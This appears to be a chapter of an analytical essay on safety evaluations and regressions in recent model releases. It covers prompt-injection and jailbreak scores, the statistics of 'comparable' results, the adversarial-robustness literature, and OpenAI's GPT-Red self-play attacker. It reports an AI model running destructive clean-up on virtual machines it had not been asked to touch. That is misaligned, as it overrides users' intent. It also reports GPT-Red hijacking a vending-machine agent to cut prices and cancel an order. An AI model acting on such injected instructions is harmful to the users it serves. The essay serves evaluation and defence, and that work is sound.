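Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight weeks after Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes it as its most robust Opus-class model to date for coding, tool use, computer use and browser use, which implies that it resists prompt injection better than both Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7.

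The clearest recovery is in refusals of malicious computer use. Anthropic ran the same 112 tasks on all three models, and the refusal rate fell from 89.29% for Opus 4.7 to 81.70% for Opus 4.8, then rose to 93.75% for Opus 5. The improvement came mainly from refusing requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents.

For prompt injection, Anthropic had replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark with a newer one from Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and the chance for a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. These figures compare Opus 5 only with Opus 4.8, so they don't directly show that it resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.7. But on the old benchmark, the success rate against Opus 4.8 had been 1.6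 times the rate against Opus 4.7 with thinking on. A reduction of nearly two-thirds would more than offset a difference of that size.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights a more striking result: no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The headline is too strong, because Opus 4.8 had already scored zero in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on and thinking off, and so had other Claude models by July. The result is good news for people who use those products, but like any saturated score, it can't show how much of the protection comes from Opus 5 itself.

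Opus 5 was also substantially more capable than Opus 4.8. A customer worried about prompt injection who had stayed with Opus 4.7 in May would therefore have gone without Opus 4.8's added abilities for only eight weeks. Nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on such a quick replacement at the time, but when a company releases models this often, customers can sometimes avoid a regression by waiting a short time for the next one.

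## ChatGPT's August 2026 update: offline regressions and live tests

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for everyday conversation, with two versions of GPT-5.6. Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, while Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had earlier offered GPT-5.6 as a restricted preview and had trained it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so even a rare kind of failure can affect many of them.

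With Opus 4.8, Anthropic argued that safeguards made up for a weaker model. In August, OpenAI made the same argument about one of its regressions, but for the most serious regression it relied on a live experiment with ChatGPT's users.

### More accurate answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, reports factual error rates on three sets of difficult prompts: some from ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, some from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the answers. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two.

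Health scores rose too. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, Luna 44.1 and Sol 54.0, after an adjustment that stops models from gaining points by writing more. On the general HealthBench test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 and Sol 55.0.

Like Opus 4.8's gains in honesty, these gains are partly safety improvements. However, OpenAI had already updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and the health table has only one column for that model, so some of the gain may have reached users before August.

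### Where the scores fell

OpenAI tested the models on difficult prompts based on real conversations, many of which earlier models had handled badly. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed the model towards a bad response, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with policy. OpenAI warns that neither kind of test shows how often failures occur in normal use.

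The table compares the new models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which was the production model. The last column gives OpenAI's assessment of Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI on Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 | Comparable |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 | Comparable |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 | Comparable |
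| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 | Comparable |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 | Comparable |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 | Different |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 | Different |
| Sexual content, minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 | Comparable |
| Simulated users: mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 | Largely comparable |
| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 | Largely comparable |
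| Simulated users: self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 | Significant regression |

The largest regression with simulated users was in conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% with the production model to 9.9% with Sol and 8.9% with Luna, the model that free users got. OpenAI mentions only Sol in its comment on these results.

The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.852 on the same test, so both new models did better than the one in ChatGPT a few months earlier. The June update greatly improved the score, and the August update reversed more than half of that gain. A company that compared each release with a fixed older model, such as the May version, would have recorded the August update as progress despite this decline.

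The share of Sol's messages that broke policy on emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the model in place of other people, rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. This was a larger relative increase than the one for self-harm, but it got less attention, and OpenAI described the result as largely comparable.

### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI counted most of Sol's lower scores as "comparable" to the production model's because the differences were not statistically significant. By that definition, the two models were comparable in six of the eight categories of difficult prompts.

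For sexual content, where the fall was significant, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. This is sensible because explicit text is fairly easy for a filter to recognise. But OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone and published no scores with the safeguard, so outsiders can't check whether it makes up for the 5.6-point loss. For gore, OpenAI described extra protections only for users it believes are under 18.

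For self-harm, OpenAI said its online experiment showed no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

In effect, OpenAI accepted the candidate on every measure where it found no significant harm, and looked for other evidence where it did find harm. This resembles the lax version of the non-inferiority rule. OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, described a similar approach. OpenAI used tests on representative prompts mainly to check for worrying regressions, and would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more substantially. Under this approach, people decide what counts as substantial after seeing the scores.

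### What a live experiment can detect

An online experiment is usually an A/B test in which the company assigns users to the two models at random, so the groups should differ only in the model they use. The conversations are also real, whereas simulated users may pressure the model in ways few people do, so a model can do worse in simulation without doing worse in practice.

A large service can detect changes even in rare conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those with a bad response rises from 1% to 3%. An experiment would need about 770 self-harm conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That means about 770,000 conversations of all kinds per group, which ChatGPT could collect quickly.

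If only one self-harm conversation in 100 resembles the simulated ones, the overall failure rate rises much less. In those conversations it still rises from 3.3% to 9.9%, as in OpenAI's test, but it stays at 1% in the rest, so the overall rate rises only from 1.02% to 1.09%. Detecting that increase would take about 380,000 self-harm conversations per group, or 380 million conversations of all kinds. The experiment would have to be roughly 500 times as large as in the previous case, although the users who press hardest face the same threefold increase in both.

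These rates are invented, but they show how both of OpenAI's results could be correct. They also show why the size of the experiment matters. OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations or bad responses in each group, so readers can't tell whether the experiment ruled out a 10% increase or only a doubling.

The two results could also differ because the offline tests scored the model without ChatGPT's outer safeguards, while a live experiment would normally include them. If those safeguards caught the additional bad responses, users were protected even though the model itself had become weaker. The live experiment could also have missed some failures. A company can't have people read every conversation, so it relies on software to find bad responses, and that software may overlook subtle ones that develop over a long exchange.

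Live tests are more informative about self-harm than about most attacks. The "adversarial" user in self-harm conversations is often someone in distress who keeps asking, and such people appear in a random sample about as often as in ordinary use. Someone seeking help with a violent plot is much rarer and may be absent from the sample. Skilled attackers may also need weeks to find a technique that works on a new model, and once they publish it, many others can copy it. A test that ends before then will miss those attacks.

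The experiment was therefore reasonable evidence that a typical conversation about self-harm had not become more dangerous. It was weaker evidence about the few users who most resemble the simulated ones, and who may be at greatest risk. OpenAI's reported results from the experiment covered self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, so they are not evidence about safety on extremism or gore.

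### How much "comparable" means

On the extremism prompts, Sol's failure rate was 9.4%, compared with 5.7% for the production model. Whether this 3.7-point difference is statistically significant depends on the number of prompts.

Suppose the published scores are the true rates, and each model answers n independent prompts. The measured difference will vary by chance from one test to the next. Its standard error, a measure of that variation, is

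SE = √[(0.943 × 0.057 + 0.906 × 0.094) ÷ n] = √(0.139 ÷ n)

At the two-sided 5% level, testers report a difference if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The power of the test is the chance that they will do so when the difference is real. A measured gap has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. For 80% power, then, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

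0.037 = 2.8 × √(0.139 ÷ n)

n = 2.8² × 0.139 ÷ 0.037² ≈ 800

So OpenAI would have needed about 800 prompts per model. It could have used fewer by giving both models the same prompts and counting those that each model passed and the other failed. If Sol failed 3.7% of the prompts that the production model passed, and passed none that the production model failed, about 210 prompts would be enough. OpenAI would need more if Sol passed any that the production model failed.

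OpenAI doesn't state how many extremism prompts it used, but the scores suggest that there were far fewer. Each of the six models on the card scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which are 50, 49 and 48 out of 53, rounded to three places. The smallest number of prompts that can produce all three scores is 53, and the next is 106. The hate scores similarly fit a total of 57 prompts.

If there were 53 extremism prompts, the production model failed three and Sol failed five. A test of that size would detect a true fall from 0.943 to 0.906 only about 11% of the time. OpenAI was right not to announce a regression based on a difference of two prompts. But the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from Sol being 14 points worse to 6 points better, so failing to find a difference in this test is very weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

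To establish non-inferiority, OpenAI would have to choose a margin and show that the loss was smaller. Suppose the margin is two points and the models are in fact equally good, each with a true score of 0.943. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs

n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.943 × 0.057 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,100 prompts per model

Collecting and grading that many difficult prompts is a lot of work, but a company of OpenAI's size could do it. OpenAI could also combine several related categories, though a gain in one could then hide a loss in another.

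On a separate extremism test with images, the production model scored 0.982, Sol 0.950 and Luna 0.930. OpenAI considered Sol's result on par and called Luna's a minor regression with low statistical significance. Both models therefore did worse than the production model on both extremism tests. Sol and Luna probably share much of their training, so these four results aren't independent, but they would have justified writing more prompts before calling the models comparable.

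The results for users under 18 raise the same problem, but with gains instead of losses. Sol's score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, and its score on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities rose from 0.725 to 0.865. OpenAI described the second increase as a gain, but also wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences. If a 17-point rise wasn't significant, the test was only as precise as one with fewer than about 50 independent prompts, and could easily have missed a loss of the same size. OpenAI may have meant its statement about significance to apply only to the other categories.

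### Jailbreaks and connectors

OpenAI tested jailbreaks on the bare model, using attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. It charted the defender's worst-case success rate at different attacker budgets and concluded that Sol and Luna performed comparably to recent models. It called the results, including any regressions, "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

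That caution is fair, but if the test is too unsettled for a regression to count against a model, it also can't show that the model is as robust as its predecessor.

One reason for the caution is that larger attacker budgets magnify grading mistakes. A single false alarm from the grading software can make a successful defence look like a failure. Suppose the software wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent. A model that never gives harmful help would still appear to fail within 50 attempts in 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, of scenarios. At that budget, the chart could reflect the grader's accuracy as much as the model's resistance to attack.

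The prompt-injection test had the opposite problem, because the models hardly failed. It used known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998, the original GPT-5.5 Instant 1.000, its May version 0.998 and Sol 1.000. In a test of 500 attacks, the difference between 0.998 and 1.000 would be a single attack. Even if those were the true rates, a test would need about 3,900 attacks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

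The table also omits Luna and the June version that Sol replaced, although OpenAI wrote that Luna was on par with earlier Instant models. A larger version of the same test would reduce the statistical error, but like any fixed test, it would still provide little evidence about new attacks.

### GPT-5.2 Instant and errors in grading

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had released a model with a much clearer fall in its jailbreak score. The December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 describes a test, adapted from the academic benchmark StrongReject, that inserts a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content. The score reportedly fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which would mean the failure rate rose fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%.

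OpenAI found that grader errors explained some of the failures. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity, which it said it would look into for future updates. It also said that GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before answering, did better than its predecessor.

Grader errors can explain a fall in score between two models only if they affect the candidate more than the older model. This can happen when the candidate writes differently, for example by discussing a dangerous subject at length without giving usable instructions. Suppose such errors caused half of the 9.8-point fall. The corrected score would be 0.927, and the failure rate would still have tripled, to 7.3%. Unless grader errors caused nearly all of the fall, OpenAI's explanation still leaves a substantial regression.

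To correct grading errors fairly, people need to recheck responses from both models. If they recheck only the candidate's failures, every grading mistake they find raises the candidate's score, while false alarms still lower the production model's score. They should also check a sample of responses that passed, because a grader can miss harmful answers.

The choice of prompts also affected the size of the fall. OpenAI had removed examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. This makes the test better at separating models but raises the failure rates. If it removed half the original examples, the failure rates on the full set would have been 1.2% and 6.1%. The increase would still be fivefold, but half as large in percentage points. A company that sets a non-inferiority margin in percentage points therefore has to keep the set of prompts fixed too.

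### The October update

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models again two months after the August update. GPT-6 Sol began to reach paying users on 7 October 2026, and GPT-6 Luna began to reach Free and Go users the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for this update, and two articles on a Chinese financial news site report many of the card's scores.

鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that both models withstood adaptive jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget. They scored 99.99% and 99.79% on a test of whether users could override higher-priority instructions. On indirect prompt injection, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80%, so that test left more room to show differences between models than the August connector test.

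Several scores for harmful content fell at the same time. The table shows falls that 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) describes as significant.

| Test | Model | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Sol | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| Self-harm | Luna | 0.932 | 0.901 |
| Gore | Luna | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.971 | 0.899 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 |

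GPT-6 was harder to trick than GPT-5.6 but broke OpenAI's policies more often on these difficult prompts, a difference that a single measure of safety would have hidden.

According to the same article, OpenAI said that the new models were more willing to answer informational questions about sensitive subjects, and that human reviewers had found most of the violations to be low in severity. OpenAI had also added classifiers to block unsuitable responses to minors. Evidence about severity is useful because a score that counts every violation equally treats a slightly too detailed answer the same as a dangerous one. If most of the additional violations were mild, and the models also refused fewer reasonable questions, users may have been better off overall.

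This explanation fits questions about sex or self-harm better than it fits emotional reliance, because a teenager who treats a chatbot as a substitute for friends is not asking for information. GPT-6 Luna's failure rate on the emotional reliance test rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. The classifiers may help, but emotional reliance is probably harder to filter than explicit content because it can build up over many messages that each look harmless.

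Losses can also build up over successive updates, as happened with the self-harm scores. On the standard prompts, ChatGPT's model for Plus and Pro users scored 0.937 in June, 0.934 in August and 0.896 in October. OpenAI judged the August score comparable to June's, then compared the October model with the August one. Since June, the failure rate had risen from 6.3% to 10.4%.

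## GPT-Red and GPT-5.6: whether resistance to attack must cost capability

In the cases so far, a company had a finished candidate and had to accept it, reject it or put protections around it. A developer can also train the candidate further. Whether that helps depends on why the model is easy to attack. If any model this capable must also be this easy to attack, further training will only raise one score by lowering the other. If the weakness comes from how the developer trained the model, different training might remove it with little loss of capability.

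Researchers argued about this for image classifiers before it became a question about agents.

### An example where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

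- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p (say 95%) and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifiers therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

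Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is far too little to reverse the reliable feature. But moving every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, so together they look exactly like the weak features of an input with the opposite label. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

Robust accuracy is limited by the inputs on which the two kinds of feature conflict. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and q the share of those inputs on which its prediction agrees with the reliable feature.

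1. Without an attack, the features conflict only when the reliable one is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. Siding with it is then a mistake. These mistakes can't exceed the total error, so (1 − p)q ≤ δ, and q ≤ δ ÷ (1 − p).
2. Under attack, the features conflict whenever the reliable one is right, which happens with probability p. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the conflicting ones it meets without an attack, so it again sides with the reliable feature in a share q of cases. This time it is correct, which gives it at most pδ ÷ (1 − p) correct answers.
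3. On the remaining attacked inputs, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. The classifier could be right only by contradicting both, and that habit would cause so many ordinary errors that it can't raise the limit.

So

robust accuracy ≤ pδ ÷ (1 − p)

If the reliable feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy (δ = 1%) can reach at most 19% robust accuracy. One with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76%, and one that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both measures. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is part of the task.

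The usual remedy for weak resistance is adversarial training. At each step, the training software searches for the change to each input that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear classifier on this task, ordinary training produces more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces 95% on both. On real images, they found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples but reduced it with the full training set.

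*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this example aren't proper adversarial examples. An alteration is supposed to leave the true label unchanged, as when a photo of a husky still shows a husky after a snow-like pattern is added. In this example, nearly every ordinary input that looks like an altered one has the other label. The objection seems right for photographs but is weaker for malware and spam, because a malicious program stays malicious however closely its author makes it resemble harmless ones.

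### A method with an adjustable tradeoff

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the tradeoff into a setting that developers can adjust. An attacker can make a classifier fail on inputs it already gets wrong, and also on inputs it gets right that lie close to the boundary where its answer changes. Error under attack is the sum of the two. Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average over all training inputs of

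L(y, f(x)) + (1/λ) × [the largest value of L(f(x), f(x′)) for any x′ within ε of x]

As before, L is the training loss, f(x) is the model's output, and ε limits how much an attacker can alter the input. The term L(y, f(x)) is small when the model labels unaltered inputs correctly. The term in brackets measures how far an attacker can move the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The weight 1/λ sets how much the bracketed term counts. When 1/λ is close to zero, TRADES is almost the same as ordinary training. When 1/λ is very large, the model can minimize the total loss by giving every input the same answer, which no attacker can change.

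The table shows results for a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories.

| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about one. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.25 points and increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%. The ordinary accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained therefore depended on the task and on how robust the network already was.

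### Why real images may not force the tradeoff

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that standard collections of images lack the overlap on which the example of Tsipras and colleagues depends. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ten-category photographs, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while attackers in typical experiments could change a pixel by at most 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was more than twice the attacker's limit in all four collections they examined.

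A gap this large is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose images from different categories are always at least 2r apart, and an attacker changes an image by less than r. The altered image is then less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest category is always right. For the ten-category photographs, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attacks.

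The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each category, whereas a developer has only a sample. When Yang and colleagues used TRADES on the same photographs, one network had a robust accuracy of about 91% on its training images but only 49% on new ones. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of particular examples. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both scores rose, the network without dropout can't have been at an unavoidable trade-off between them.

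The more recent classifier comparisons described earlier also suggest that the amount of accuracy lost in exchange for resistance varies a good deal. Some replacement image classifiers improved both ordinary and robust accuracy, and malware detectors with almost equal F1 scores in 2026 differed hugely in resistance. The tradeoff in classifiers seems to be common in practice, and better methods can reduce it, although it could still be unavoidable in tasks where the categories themselves overlap.

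### What carries over to language models

Nobody can measure the distance between two emails as precisely as the distance between two images, so neither proof applies directly. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the tradeoff was unavoidable because an attacked input was indistinguishable from an ordinary input that needed a different answer. This suggests checking whether the same is true of emails.

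Some jailbreaks use the same words as a legitimate request. For example, a pupil might pose as a teacher to get an AI homework tutor to write an essay, and a real teacher could send exactly the same message. A model given only the message must either help both or refuse both.

A model usually has more information to help it recognize a prompt injection than to recognize impersonation. An instruction typed by the user and the same words in a stranger's email reach the model through different channels, which developers can label. In principle, a model can follow the instruction when it comes from the user and ignore it in the email, with no loss of usefulness. Some cases are harder, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a shared document says. Still, there is more reason to hope that models can resist prompt injection with little loss of usefulness than that they can do the same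 for impersonation.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, mainly to find prompt injections and use them in training. OpenAI announced the system in *GPT-Red* (2026), and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues give a much fuller account in their own *GPT-Red* (2026).

They trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models improve by competing. A round of training for prompt injection works roughly as follows:

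1. The training software picks a defender, a task for it to do, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data.
2. The software chooses something that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red may change only that.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees the responses and submits a final version.
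4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
5. The defender encounters the final version while doing its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. The software updates both models so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

The defender must finish its task to earn the reward. Without this requirement, it could earn full reward by ignoring all email or stopping whenever a page looked odd. It therefore has to use the legitimate part of an email while ignoring the hostile part.

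The jailbreak training lacks this protection. A more harmful answer from the defender raises GPT-Red's reward and lowers the defender's. The researchers intend the defender to refuse only when appropriate, but a defender that refused everything would also score well on the measure they describe. However, they rejected attacks that didn't resemble plausible conversations, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

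GPT-Red trained against many defenders, so it had to look for each model's particular weaknesses. In early experiments with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow group of attacks. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, defenders became more robust, and faster, when the attacker trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks and included some of them in GPT-5.6's training.

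### The results

OpenAI tested GPT-Red as an attacker by recreating scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had tried to hijack agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Part of that gap is probably because GPT-Red could try drafts on the defender and revise them. Wallace and colleagues found that the same access made the ordinary GPT-5.5 model a much better attacker. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without that access, it did about as well as the people. The researchers also note that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

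After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also succeeded in attacking a live product, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier. The announcement doesn't give either model's failure rate, and a fall from 30% to 5% would matter much more to users than one from 0.6% to 0.1%. Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

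In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions through the chat, so it is closer to a jailbreak than to an attack hidden in an email. Indirect injections, which are hidden in material an agent reads, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the small Luna.

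The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once. The later rates, which are under 4%, are shares of all attempts, including early drafts that GPT-Red went on to improve. It could have broken a much larger share of scenarios, so we can't conclude from these figures that success fell from 84% to under 4%.

These tests used the bare model, so attacks on OpenAI's products, which add further protections, should succeed less often.

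Resistance to jailbreaks improved much less, if at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol's performance against adaptive jailbreaks as similar to GPT-5.5's. That fits the idea that jailbreak resistance involves a harder tradeoff with capability, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection.

### Whether normal capabilities were unaffected

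In its announcement, OpenAI says it tested general capabilities and over-refusal and found that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". If so, the gain in robustness had no drawback except the cost of training.

Wallace and colleagues say in the announcement that they built tests of over-refusal, but they report no scores from those tests or for general capability. Their best support for the claim is that training rewards defenders for finishing the task, which favors defenders that stay useful. That is a good reason to expect a small loss, but the announcement doesn't show how large the loss is.

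The system card's capability scores show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable overall than GPT-5.5. Its score on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, rose from 51.8 to 60.5. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on a test of completing difficult tasks without overwriting a user's work. OpenAI therefore improved both capability and resistance to injection in the same release, which is more than Anthropic managed in computer use with Opus 4.8.

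But a comparison with GPT-5.5 can't show that robustness training didn't reduce capability, because the two models differ in many other ways. If the other changes would have raised the HealthBench Professional score by 10 points and robustness training lowered it by 1.3, the score would still have risen by the same 8.7 points. To measure the effect of robustness training, OpenAI would have to train two versions of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether their training included GPT-Red's attacks, then compare their capabilities. The researchers ran experiments of this kind on a smaller model with different attackers, but they report only robustness results from them.

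Even for that comparison, if both versions complete about 80% of tasks, OpenAI would need roughly 25,000 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under one percentage point. "Unaffected" can therefore mean only that any loss was too small for the tests to detect, and readers don't know how large a loss the tests could miss.

Capability tests can also miss changes in behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding work. In one case, it couldn't find three virtual machines a user had asked it to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI suspects the model's greater persistence is partly responsible and says such behaviour remains rare. There is no evidence that training against GPT-Red caused this behaviour. Still, rewarding a model for finishing its task despite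 interference could plausibly make it more persistent, and comparing two versions could also check for this.

### When the attacker is also the examiner

GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and then supplied most of the attacks used to test it. GPT-5.6 could therefore have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. The researchers tried to rule this out by keeping some attacks out of training. The table shows GPT-5.6's results on several tests.

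| Test | Attacks GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks absent from training | From just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| A class of direct injection that an early GPT-Red discovered | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | 100% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | 91.0% for Sol (GPT-5.4: 69.7%) |

The tasks left out of training included all agentic coding, so GPT-5.6 must have learned something more general than a list of attacks. But on the most demanding tests, between a tenth and a half of the attacks still worked. The researchers had selected those attacks for their strength, so the results don't contradict the 0.05% figure, but they show how much such a rate depends on which attacks testers count.

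GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI only replayed attacks that people had made on older models.

GPT-Red was at a disadvantage too, because it had never trained against GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. In the self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.6 when GPT-Red's success rate was at one of these low points. Testing GPT-5.6 against a version of GPT-Red that had trained against it would better show how long the improvement lasts.

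Using GPT-Red to both train and test the model creates another problem. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several messages, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as weak at the latter. It will produce few good training examples of these attacks, so the model may remain vulnerable to them, and GPT-Red will rarely find that vulnerability in testing. A low success rate is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to these attacks than to the ones GPT-Red is better at. TechRepublic concludes that independent testing is still needed to show how well the gains carry over to other applications.

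### When to keep training

GPT-5.6 shows that a developer can make a model much more resistant to prompt injection while its main capabilities improve. It doesn't prove that robustness never reduces capability, but a developer with a less robust candidate should at least consider more training before treating the regression as an unavoidable result of making the model more capable.

A regression is most clearly avoidable when another model is at least as capable and more robust. Claude Opus 5, which followed Opus 4.8 by eight weeks, was both, so Opus 4.8's abilities can't have required its weakness to attack. Developers can also measure utility and attack success at several points during training. If attacks are becoming less successful and utility is steady, the developer has good reason to continue. If each reduction in successful attacks now lowers utility by several points, the developer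 has reached a real tradeoff, at least with that method, and the usual decision rules apply. Developers can't always restore earlier training, because they may have dropped it for causing other harm, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.8.

The email company from the worked example can put a value on further training. Suppose it handles a million tasks a week, faces 10 attacks per 1,000 tasks, and will replace the candidate after 20 weeks. Four more weeks of training would cut the candidate's attack success rate from 3% to 1% and leave its utility at 88%. With $2 for a completed task and $500 for a successful attack, the net values are:

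| Model | Net value per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Production model | $1,550 |
| Candidate as it is | $1,610 |
| Candidate after further training | $1,710 |

Further training is worth $100 per 1,000 tasks, or $1.6 million over the remaining 16 weeks, so the company should do it if it costs less than that. Meanwhile, it can run the candidate as it is, since holding it back for four weeks would cost $240,000. If there were 20 attacks per 1,000 tasks, the production model would be the better one to run during the wait. Whether to keep training is therefore a separate decision from which model to run in the meantime. A company can reasonably release a less robust model while it works on a better one, unless a single successful attack could be a disaster.

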